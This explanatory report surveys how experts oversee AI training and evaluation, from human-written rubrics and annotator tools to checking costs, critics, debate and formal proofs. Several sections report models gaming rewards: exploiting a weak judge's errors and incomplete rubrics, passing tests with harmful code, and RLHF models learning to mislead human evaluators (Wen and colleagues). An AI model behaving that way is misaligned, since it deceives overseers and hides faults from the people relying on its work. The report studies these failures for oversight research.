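Human rubrics look much more valuable in tests of judging. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. Two annotators independently wrote criteria for each question without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged the two sets. Seven AI judges then chose between the answers using either these criteria or their own. The human criteria raised the judges' accuracy by 22 to 28 percentage points. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, went from 57.8% to 84.9%.

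In one question about savings, a user asks how much "120000 for 30 year" will come to, without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric required the answer to notice the missing rate and ask for it. The model-written rubric missed this and checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3%. The most complete automatic method recovered only 54% of the human criteria, and generating more rubrics didn't help. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two randomly chosen human criteria per question, but only 58.0% with a full rubric of its own.

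These results show less about expertise than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues describe the annotators as experts, but noticing a missing interest rate does not require a finance degree. A careful generalist might have written the same criterion, and the benchmark did not test whether one could.

The 27-point gap is also much larger than it would be on ordinary questions, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept pairs with complicated instructions, pairs in which the worse answer looked better, and pairs on which judges reasoned badly. In one group, the worse answer was at least one and a half times as long as the better one. In GRPO, the judge instead scores many ordinary answers from the same model. This difference may partly explain why the trained models in *Rubrics as Rewards* differed by only 2.8 points between physicians' rubrics and those a model wrote unaided, although the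 two scales aren't directly comparable.

### Learning rubrics from people's choices

With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, accuracy on RubricBench was 83.1% using human rubrics and 59.0% using the judge's own. Three months after the benchmark appeared, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) nearly closed this 24.1-point gap without any human rubrics. Their method, described in *Support Vector Rubrics*, reached 82.8%, which is three pairs out of 1,147 below the result with human rubrics.

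Sun and colleagues argue that models write poor rubrics because they describe a good answer in general terms, such as "clear" and "complete", which fit a bad answer almost as well. Their method looks for criteria that separate two similar answers:

1. A model looks at pairs for which the preferred answer is known and proposes criteria that distinguish it from the other. The researchers merge duplicates into a shared bank, which eventually holds about 1,000 criteria.
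2. A judge compares both answers in each pair on each criterion. The result, z, runs from −1.25 to 1.25 and is positive if the first answer is better.
3. A small neural network learns which criteria are relevant to a question. It gives each one a relevance α (alpha), and most criteria get zero. The method also learns an overall importance w for each criterion.
4. The method finds pairs that it still gets wrong or barely gets right. A model writes plausible but worse answers to those questions, and the next round adds criteria that expose the difference.

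The first answer wins if the sum of α × w × z over the selected criteria is above zero. The example below uses invented numbers to compare the curt ibuprofen answer, which includes the kidney warning, with the warm one, which omits it.

| Criterion | α | w | z | α × w × z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns about the user's other medicines | 0.5 | 2.0 | +1.25 | +1.250 |
| Gives clear practical steps | 0.3 | 1.0 | −1.25 | −0.375 |
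| Has a friendly tone | 0.2 | 0.5 | −1.25 | −0.125 |
| Total | | | | +0.750 |

The safer answer wins because the method has learnt to give one criterion more weight than the other two. If all three counted equally, that answer would lose by 1.25. On RubricBench, giving the selected criteria equal weight cut accuracy from 82.8% to 64.3%.

Learning the weights still takes human judgement. Sun and colleagues started from 36,591 comparisons in HelpSteer3, an Nvidia dataset in which people chose between answers to general, scientific, programming and multilingual questions. At $2.50 each, that many comparisons would cost about $91,000, as much as roughly 170 expert rubrics. The resulting bank can be used for any number of new questions. If every comparison needed an expert, the total would be about $435,000. Sun and colleagues didn't vary who made the choices, so their results don't show how much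 of the extra spending would be worthwhile.

The result does not show that human rubrics are no longer needed, for two reasons. First, the test resembles the training data, since RubricBench took some of its questions from HelpSteer3, although Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text. Second, on three broader tests of judging, the method averaged 87.2%, against 87.0% for the same judge with no rubric.

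Second, human rubrics remained better on safety, with 92.5% against 83.8%. RubricBench has only about 80 safety pairs, so that lead is about seven pairs, but the other tests also suggest that the method is weaker on safety. On RewardBench's safety questions, the method scored 82.8%, while the judge without rubrics scored 91.4%. Dangerous omissions are rare in ordinary preference data, so a method that learns from such data may give them too little weight. This weakness would be especially serious in a chatbot that answers questions about medicines.

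The human and learnt rubrics also made different mistakes. Exactly one was right on 307 pairs, and both were wrong on only 42. A developer could therefore apply both and send the disagreements to a person. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) tried a different combination for medical questions, showing a model the rubrics that physicians had written for similar questions. The model's rubrics became more like the physicians' and better at telling good answers from bad. All of these results measure how well rubrics judge answers, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that their rubrics produce a better trained model.

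### What training does to an incomplete rubric

A judge applies a rubric once to each answer, but training pushes a model toward any answers that score well under it, including kinds the rubric's author didn't anticipate. To measure the effect, Mahmoud and colleagues, who also worked at Scale AI, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with rubrics from a large automatically generated collection. Three leading models then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when the rubric was withheld.

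The answers had become more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The rubrics encouraged this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded including something, and only 8.6% depended on whether a claim was true or whether the answer avoided unwanted content. Physicians did somewhat better in HealthBench, where 22.5% of the weight depended on truth or avoidance, but they too mostly listed things to include. It is easier to list what a good answer about ibuprofen should mention than to foresee every dangerous thing a bad one might add.

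The judge model also matters. When GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, the trained model learnt to exploit its mistakes. Early in the medical training, the three leading models unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly credited. By the end they rejected 65%. With a stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. About a third of the wrongly credited criteria had several parts, of which the answer met only some. Even an expert's rubric can therefore produce poor training if a weak model applies it. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for both training and scoring, which is another reason not to read much into small differences between their models.

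Mahmoud and colleagues trained each model only once and used AI models rather than physicians to assess the final answers. The judges without a rubric might also have undervalued useful detail, but that would not easily explain the fall in factual correctness, which happened while the official reward was rising.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find the gaps in a rubric before training starts. Their method, RubricArmor, has one model write an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious fault. In one of their examples, the rubric checks only that the answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also puts Paris in Asia gets full marks. A second model confirms the fault, a third revises the rubric, and the cycle repeats up to seven times. The revised rubrics had hardly any more criteria than the originals, so most of the improvement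 came from better criteria.

Yang and colleagues then trained three small models on rubrics for 2,000 real chat requests. A model wrote every rubric, using either the team's method, RubricArmor, or one of four others. RubricArmor did best on 13 of 15 measures. In one comparison that corrected for length, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's win rate was 28.9% before training, 30.2% after training on rubrics that a model wrote in one step, and 33.6% after training on RubricArmor's rubrics.

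This kind of checking could do some of the work of the pharmacist who noticed that a medical rubric had no penalty for telling patients to stop their blood-pressure tablets. But the attacking model has to find that flaw, and the confirming model has to identify it as dangerous. When neither has the relevant knowledge, they will approve the rubric, and the model trained on it may learn to exploit the flaw.

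### Better tools for the same annotators

Preference comparisons show a similar pattern. Liu and colleagues, who built the Skywork reward models, started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 across several tests, then added comparisons that different kinds of annotator had checked. When language models alone checked them, the score rose by 0.1, which could easily be chance. When people checked them, it rose by 2.3. When the language models were shown similar examples that people had labelled, the score was 0.9 higher than when they checked unaided. These scores measure the reward model's judgement, not the performance of a chatbot trained with it.

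Liu and colleagues combined the two approaches because people could not have checked all 26 million comparisons in the final dataset. They did not show that the combination was more accurate than careful people working alone.

In another of their experiments, the same annotators labelled three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions. This experiment may be more useful to a developer deciding what to pay for.

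| What the annotators had | Gain in the reward model's score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 0.4 |
| Also a model's notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a strict procedure | 3.2 |

The annotators' knowledge and credentials did not change, so the gain from 0.4 to 3.2 came from how they worked. Without help, they added little more than the language models had. When they had help, they were required to look up factual claims and have a model run code to check whether it worked, but they were still responsible for the final decision. The project used fewer than 20 trained annotators, at 10 to 70 cents a comparison. A developer that now gives physicians only two answers and a deadline might gain more by improving the tools than by finding better physicians. The experiment did not test whether specialists with the same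 tools would have done better still.

### What verifiable rewards left for experts to do

In mathematics and programming, developers have replaced much of this labelling with programs that mark answers, an approach DeepSeek-R1 made famous in early 2025. If a model attempts 2,000 problems 64 times each, a program can mark all 128,000 answers without a reward model or comparisons by annotators. Gunjal and colleagues point out that this kind of verifiable reward is a rubric with a single criterion.

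People still have to supply suitable problems and correct answer keys. With GRPO, the harm from a wrong key depends on whether any of the model's attempts match it. If none of the 64 attempts match, they all score zero and the model learns nothing, which wastes computing but does no direct harm. If one attempt matches, it is the only one above average, and training reinforces it. Even if only 2% of attempts match, a group of 64 has a 73% chance of including at least one.

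As with Humanity's Last Exam, models can help find errors in the answer key. A mathematician can start with the problems on which most of a model's attempts agree on an answer that differs from the key. This won't reveal problems on which the model gives the same wrong answer as the key.

In programming, experts often contribute mainly by writing tests, which can be incomplete in the same way as a medical rubric. If a program is supposed to merge two customer databases and no test includes two customers with the same name, a model can earn full reward for code that deletes one customer's record. An engineer who has seen this bug before will include a test for it.

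## Whether experts can oversee AI on tasks at the limit of their ability

An engineer can write a test for a database bug in a few minutes because they already know what tends to go wrong. On harder work, a reviewer may need days to find out what could have gone wrong, and some faults may go unnoticed. Data suppliers expect this difficulty to make experts more valuable, while some safety researchers think relying on experts only postpones the problem.

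Experts may be unable to oversee AI because too few people understand the work, because each check takes too many hours, or because nobody can judge the work however long they spend on it. Higher pay eventually attracts more people and a bigger budget buys more hours, but neither solves the third problem, which needs a different remedy.

### Too few people who understand the work

Very few people can check some of what models now produce in theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems from more than 30 physicists, on subjects from fluid flow to black holes. Each answer is hard to guess but easy for a program to mark. The team doubts that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50. Even within one branch of the field, a single expert might often be unable to attempt every problem.

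One of the problems is to adapt a published calculation about black holes in five dimensions to four. An author of the original paper needed about a day to do this. Chandra and colleagues estimate that, before modern AI agents, only a few experts had the background to solve it, and that they would have needed several days. The time needed to produce an answer key therefore depends heavily on finding the right person.

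OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 problems right for $116, or $2.33 per problem. A physicist paid $170 an hour, the top rate advertised for condensed-matter specialists, costs $1,360 for an eight-hour day, nearly 600 times the model's cost per problem. A developer can therefore produce answers to such problems much faster than the few qualified people can read them. Higher pay might draw some of them away from other work, but training new experts takes years.

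### What it costs to check a 27-hour task

Software has far more specialists, but models now do much longer software tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks this with the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a horizon of up to 27 hours for public models on METR's new, harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

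Suppose a specialist who earns $150 an hour has to check a 27-hour task. Redoing it from scratch would cost $4,050. If checking takes a tenth as long, it costs $405. In general,

cost of a check = hourly pay × hours to do the task × checking ratio,

where the checking ratio is the time it takes to check the work divided by the time it takes to do it. A year contains three and a third doublings of 3.6 months, which multiply the length of the task by about ten.

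| | Length of task | Redoing it | Checking at 27% | Checking at 10% | Checking at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | 27 hours | $4,050 | $1,090 | $405 | $41 |
| Six months later | 86 hours | $12,900 | $3,470 | $1,290 | $129 |
| A year later | 272 hours | $40,800 | $11,000 | $4,080 | $408 |

If the trend continues, a check will still cost about $405 in a year only if specialists can check work in about 1% of the time it takes to do. Halving their pay would offset only 3.6 months of growth. Whether people can keep checking such work therefore depends mainly on how long checking takes relative to doing the work.

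A developer can save money by checking a random sample of tasks. If 300 randomly chosen tasks have no serious faults, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the tasks have one. At a checking ratio of 10%, those 300 checks cost $121,500 now and would cost about $1.2 million in a year. The 1% limit holds only if specialists notice every serious fault. If they notice only half, the same result rules out only a fault rate above about 2%, and if nobody can recognise the fault, finding none in the sample is not evidence that it is rare.

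Sampling helps less in training, where every attempt needs a score. Erdil and colleagues assumed 64 attempts per task, and having specialists check that many would cost $25,920. Developers who train models on tasks this long have to use programs or AI feedback for nearly all the scoring, and reserve their experts for designing and auditing it.

### How long professionals take to review AI work

OpenAI's published figures imply that checking a model's work takes a professional 27% as long as doing the work. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, turned their own work into tasks for AI models. On a set of 220 tasks, a professional took an average of 404 minutes to do the work, which cost $361 at typical wages. Another professional took 109 minutes, worth $86, to assess a model's version. At the same ratio,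 a 27-hour task would take 7.3 hours to check.

The ratio is approximate because professionals reported their own working times, while software recorded the reviewing times. Three-quarters of the tasks took ten hours or less, so the ratio may differ for tasks that take most of a week.

Patwardhan and colleagues used these figures to estimate whether professionals save time by letting a model try first. The professional reviews the model's version and does the task from scratch if it isn't good enough. If w is the share of tasks on which the model's version is good enough, the expected time in minutes is

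model's time + 109 + (1 − w) × 404.

The model takes only a few minutes, so the professional saves time if w is above roughly 27%. GPT-4o had a w of 12.5%, and using it slowed the professional down. GPT-5 had a w of 39%, and using it made the work 1.12 times as fast. Without any review, GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as a professional.

Models have improved since then, but review limits how much time a better model can save. Even if every version were good enough, a professional who spent 109 minutes reviewing each one would complete at most 3.7 times as many tasks as before. Skipping the review saves far more time, so employers are more tempted to skip it as models improve.

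The estimate leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. Other professionals rated the GPT-5 work that had lost to a person's, and about 3% of their ratings were "catastrophic", a category that included wrong diagnoses and recommending fraud. If GPT-5 lost on about 60% of tasks, it made a catastrophic mistake on roughly one task in 55. Reviewing 55 tasks costs about $4,700, so reviewing everything pays for itself if the average catastrophic mistake would cost more than that and reviewers reliably catch such mistakes.

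Even after reviews this long, professionals often disagreed about whether the model's version was better than the human one. They agreed 71% of the time, counting it as partial agreement when only one of them called a tie. An automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with them 66% of the time. Agreement was highest for weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a person's. When professionals re-examined comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, 23% of their ratings favoured GPT-5.

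Lower agreement doesn't necessarily mean that professionals are getting worse at judging, because it is hard to choose between two good versions. But developers need more reviewers to detect a smaller difference, and longer tasks make each review more expensive.

### Why METR finds progress harder to measure

METR has the same difficulty when it measures models. To place a task on its scale, it needs to know how long the task takes a skilled person. The tasks behind its original calculation mostly took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, and models were soon completing most of them. With few unsolved tasks left, the results depended more on METR's statistical choices. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but changed those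 of earlier models less.

Longer tasks solve this problem but are expensive to calibrate. The LessWrong essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. At $150 an hour, 3,200 hours would cost $480,000, so the higher figure seems to reflect much higher rates or many failed attempts. METR did not have people do most of the tasks in its new suite. The human times are mostly estimates, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

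These uncertainties affect the level of the checking costs more than their growth. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same margins apply to the newest figures, the 27-hour horizon could be from 12 to 62 hours, and the $405 check could cost between about $180 and $930. The check would still become 8 to 13 times as expensive in a year. The doubling time could also change if METR gave its harder tasks to more capable people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

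Horizons are also much shorter in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task that their models complete 80% of the time. By Faisal's account, it was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Most of the work that companies delegate to AI may therefore not need a 7-hour review yet. But a program usually can't check messy everyday work, so a person has to review more of it.

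METR's latest tests also include work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design evaluations for its own researchers, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Chandra and colleagues had a similar impression in physics, though they could not quantify it. When they asked agents for new research problems, the agents concentrated on details that a physicist might find uninteresting.

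Experts can still tell when a model has fallen short on this kind of work. Models are furthest ahead on work that a program can check, while people remain ahead on some work that only people can check. Oversight will be hardest when models overtake people on work that no program can check. A year ago, METR rated every model "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has now reached "borderline above the bar". METR has only a few such tasks, so it is hard to predict how quickly models will improve. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that these tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

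### Answers that get past their graders

Chandra and colleagues initially marked the model Astra wrong on several physics problems besides the one it finally missed. When they looked more closely and consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions to those other problems. Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in each of these cases.

The physicists recognised their mistakes once a different answer gave them a reason to look, so they were able to judge the work, though it took a lot of checking. However, the errors came to light only because Astra's answer differed from theirs. Some of the physicists had used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes it more likely that Astra and a physicist would make the same mistake and nobody would notice.

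A correct final answer can also come from bad reasoning. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) tested 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory. The best scored above 95%, but models sometimes reached the right answer by reasoning that did not support it. *PHYRD* (2026), another set of physics research problems, also distinguishes numerical agreement from a valid argument. A program can easily check whether two numbers match, but anyone who wants to use the model's method on a new problem still needs an expert to read the derivation.

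Training can make wrong answers harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People had three to ten minutes to evaluate each answer. RLHF made the models better at convincing these people but not at doing the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs.

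That experiment used models that are now old and gave evaluators only minutes, so it is mainly evidence about what happens when checks are too short. But the underlying problem remains, as Mahmoud and colleagues' medical training showed in 2026.

Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding the models only for correct answers, which meant matching the official answer for the reading questions and passing every test for the programs. Correctness improved, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the training had not improved the explanations, and people often marked answers as "unsure". Rewarding correctness therefore avoids teaching a model to persuade, but it doesn't make good work easy to recognise. It also requires someone who can write a correct answer key.

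### Testing supervision while experts still know the answers

The sandwiching experiments that Cotra proposed can measure how far AI help closes the gap between non-experts and experts. For example, people with no medical training could judge 200 chatbot answers about combining medicines, first alone and then with a model's help, while pharmacists mark their judgements. If the non-experts are right 55% of the time alone and 75% with help, and pharmacists would be right 90% of the time, the help has closed 20 points of a 35-point gap, or 57% of it.

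In Bowman and colleagues' simplified version, participants chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering difficult exam questions and questions about long passages they had little time to read. They did substantially better than the assistant alone or people without it. On the passages, the assistant mainly made up for the lack of time, so the result is encouraging for checks that would otherwise take too many hours. It is weaker evidence about work that nobody can judge, because every question had a known answer.

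Sandwiching experiments also need experts who outperform the model, and this is becoming harder to arrange. Leading models now beat specialists on closed questions such as those in GPQA, so researchers have to use weaker models or choose tasks on which experts still do better, such as designing evaluations. They then have to assume that a method that works on models below expert level will also work on models above it. No sandwiching experiment can test that assumption directly, because nobody would be able to mark the results.

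### AI critics that point to possible faults

Another way to lower the checking ratio is to use a model to point reviewers to possible errors. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024) trained a model to write criticisms of code. As part of the method, people inserted subtle bugs into model-written code, so the researchers knew what a good criticism should mention. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, evaluators preferred the model's criticisms to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. The model also caught more bugs than the human reviewers.

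But the critic also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer false ones. Part of the expert's job in such a team is to reject false alarms, which takes less time than finding every bug but still requires understanding the code.

Suppose a critic flags ten passages in a 27-hour piece of work and the expert needs 15 minutes to assess each one. The check takes 2.5 hours instead of the 7.3 hours implied by GDPval, which lowers the ratio of checking time to working time from 27% to about 9%. The expert saves this time by not reading the rest, so any fault the critic misses remains. A developer would still have to pay for some full reviews to find out how often that happens.

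Critics can help outside mathematics and code. OpenAI's critic found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless, and most of those tasks did not involve code. An automated analysis of the answers in *TheoPhysEval* found two questions that did not fully specify their conventions, even after the physicists and organisers had finished work on them. A critic is most useful when a fault is hard to notice but easy to confirm. If it flags that the ibuprofen answer omits the kidney risk, even a generalist can look that up in a few minutes. If it flags an answer to a suicidal user as too cold, the reviewer has little to look up, and two psychiatrists may disagree about whether the criticism is right.

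A critic can also share the weaknesses of the model it checks. GDPval's automated grader, which used OpenAI's GPT-5, agreed less closely with professionals when it assessed capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers. A critic from another developer should help, though models trained on similar text may still make some of the same mistakes.

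### Debate between models

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Proponents hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. Debate could also reduce the amount of checking relative to the length of the work, because the models can narrow a long argument down to one disputed step. A judge might then read one page of a 100-page derivation.

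An early test by Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. The debaters could quote the stories, and a program verified the quotations, so the judges had some facts they could trust. A dispute about ibuprofen could work similarly if both models had to quote published guidance.

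In the 2025 paper *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge claims about Covid-19. People judged the claims more accurately after hearing two opposing AI advisers than after hearing one. This is useful evidence from outside mathematics and code, although the researchers chose claims whose truth they already knew.

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) examined how the chance of successful supervision changes as the supervised model becomes more capable than its supervisor. The supervisors were also AI models, and the researchers rated every model's general ability on the Elo scale used in chess. When the supervised model was 400 points stronger, a gap at which the better chess player is expected to score about 91%, supervision succeeded 52% of the time in a debate game. It succeeded 10% of the time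 when the supervisor had to detect a backdoor hidden in code. Even in debate, supervision failed nearly half the time, which isn't adequate protection for dangerous work.

A debater can also build an argument so long and complicated that its opponent suspects a mistake but can't locate it. The judge then has to choose between a detailed case and a vague objection. Debate helps less with disagreements about values, such as how cautious a chatbot should be with a patient in pain.

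### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, formal proof largely avoids all three limits. The model writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small, trusted program checks that every step follows from the ones before. Human reviewers then only have to confirm that the formal statement being proved means what they intended. That might take two hours whether the proof would have taken a mathematician a week or a decade, so the checking ratio falls as the work gets harder.

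AI agents have used this approach on some very hard problems. Chandra and colleagues cite OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million, and a proof of a long-standing conjecture in percolation theory. Both have computer-checked versions. Chandra and colleagues also note that some people who prompted agents to solve open problems had no formal mathematical expertise. These people could not have judged the proofs by reading them, but a proof checker could verify them.

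The statement being proved still has to be right. Suppose a hospital wants a program that calculates doses, and a proof that it never recommends more than the safe maximum. A program that always recommends zero satisfies that statement. A pharmacist would see that the statement also needs a minimum effective dose, and would probably add a rule for patients with kidney disease. A statement can also be true but useless because it applies only under a condition that no real case meets.

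Formal proof helps with programs as well as mathematics, because both have exact rules, but it is of little use for most expert work. A computer can check that a physical prediction follows from a theory, but only an experiment can show whether the theory is true. A computer can also prove that a dose calculator obeys its limits, but not that the limits are medically sensible or that patients will understand the instructions. In medicine, law and finance, developers will therefore have to rely mainly on critics, debate and other ways of helping people judge the work.

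### What experts still have to validate

All these methods leave experts with less to read and more responsibility for each decision. An expert who might once have written 2,000 medical rubrics could, with a good critic, spend that time working out which faults the critic tends to miss. What they learn would affect every answer the critic later helps to check.

A developer can measure how many faults reviewers catch by planting some. Pharmacists could insert 100 realistic mistakes into otherwise good answers, and generalists with a critic could then try to find them. If the generalists find 80, their true detection rate is probably between about 72% and 88%. The developer can use that rate to adjust the results from random samples. If assisted reviewers find serious faults in 1% of sampled answers and catch 80% of such faults, about 1.25% of answers have serious faults.

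The planted faults have to resemble real model errors. A missing kidney warning is easy to plant because pharmacists already know that it matters. A model more capable than the pharmacists might make mistakes that nobody would think to plant, and a high score on the planted faults would then be little evidence that reviewers could catch the real ones. Developers can reduce this risk by looking for faults that emerge later, when a patient is harmed, an experiment fails or a newer model gives a different answer. Each of these events gives experts a reason to look again, as Astra's answers did for the physicists, although some happen only after the fault has caused harm.
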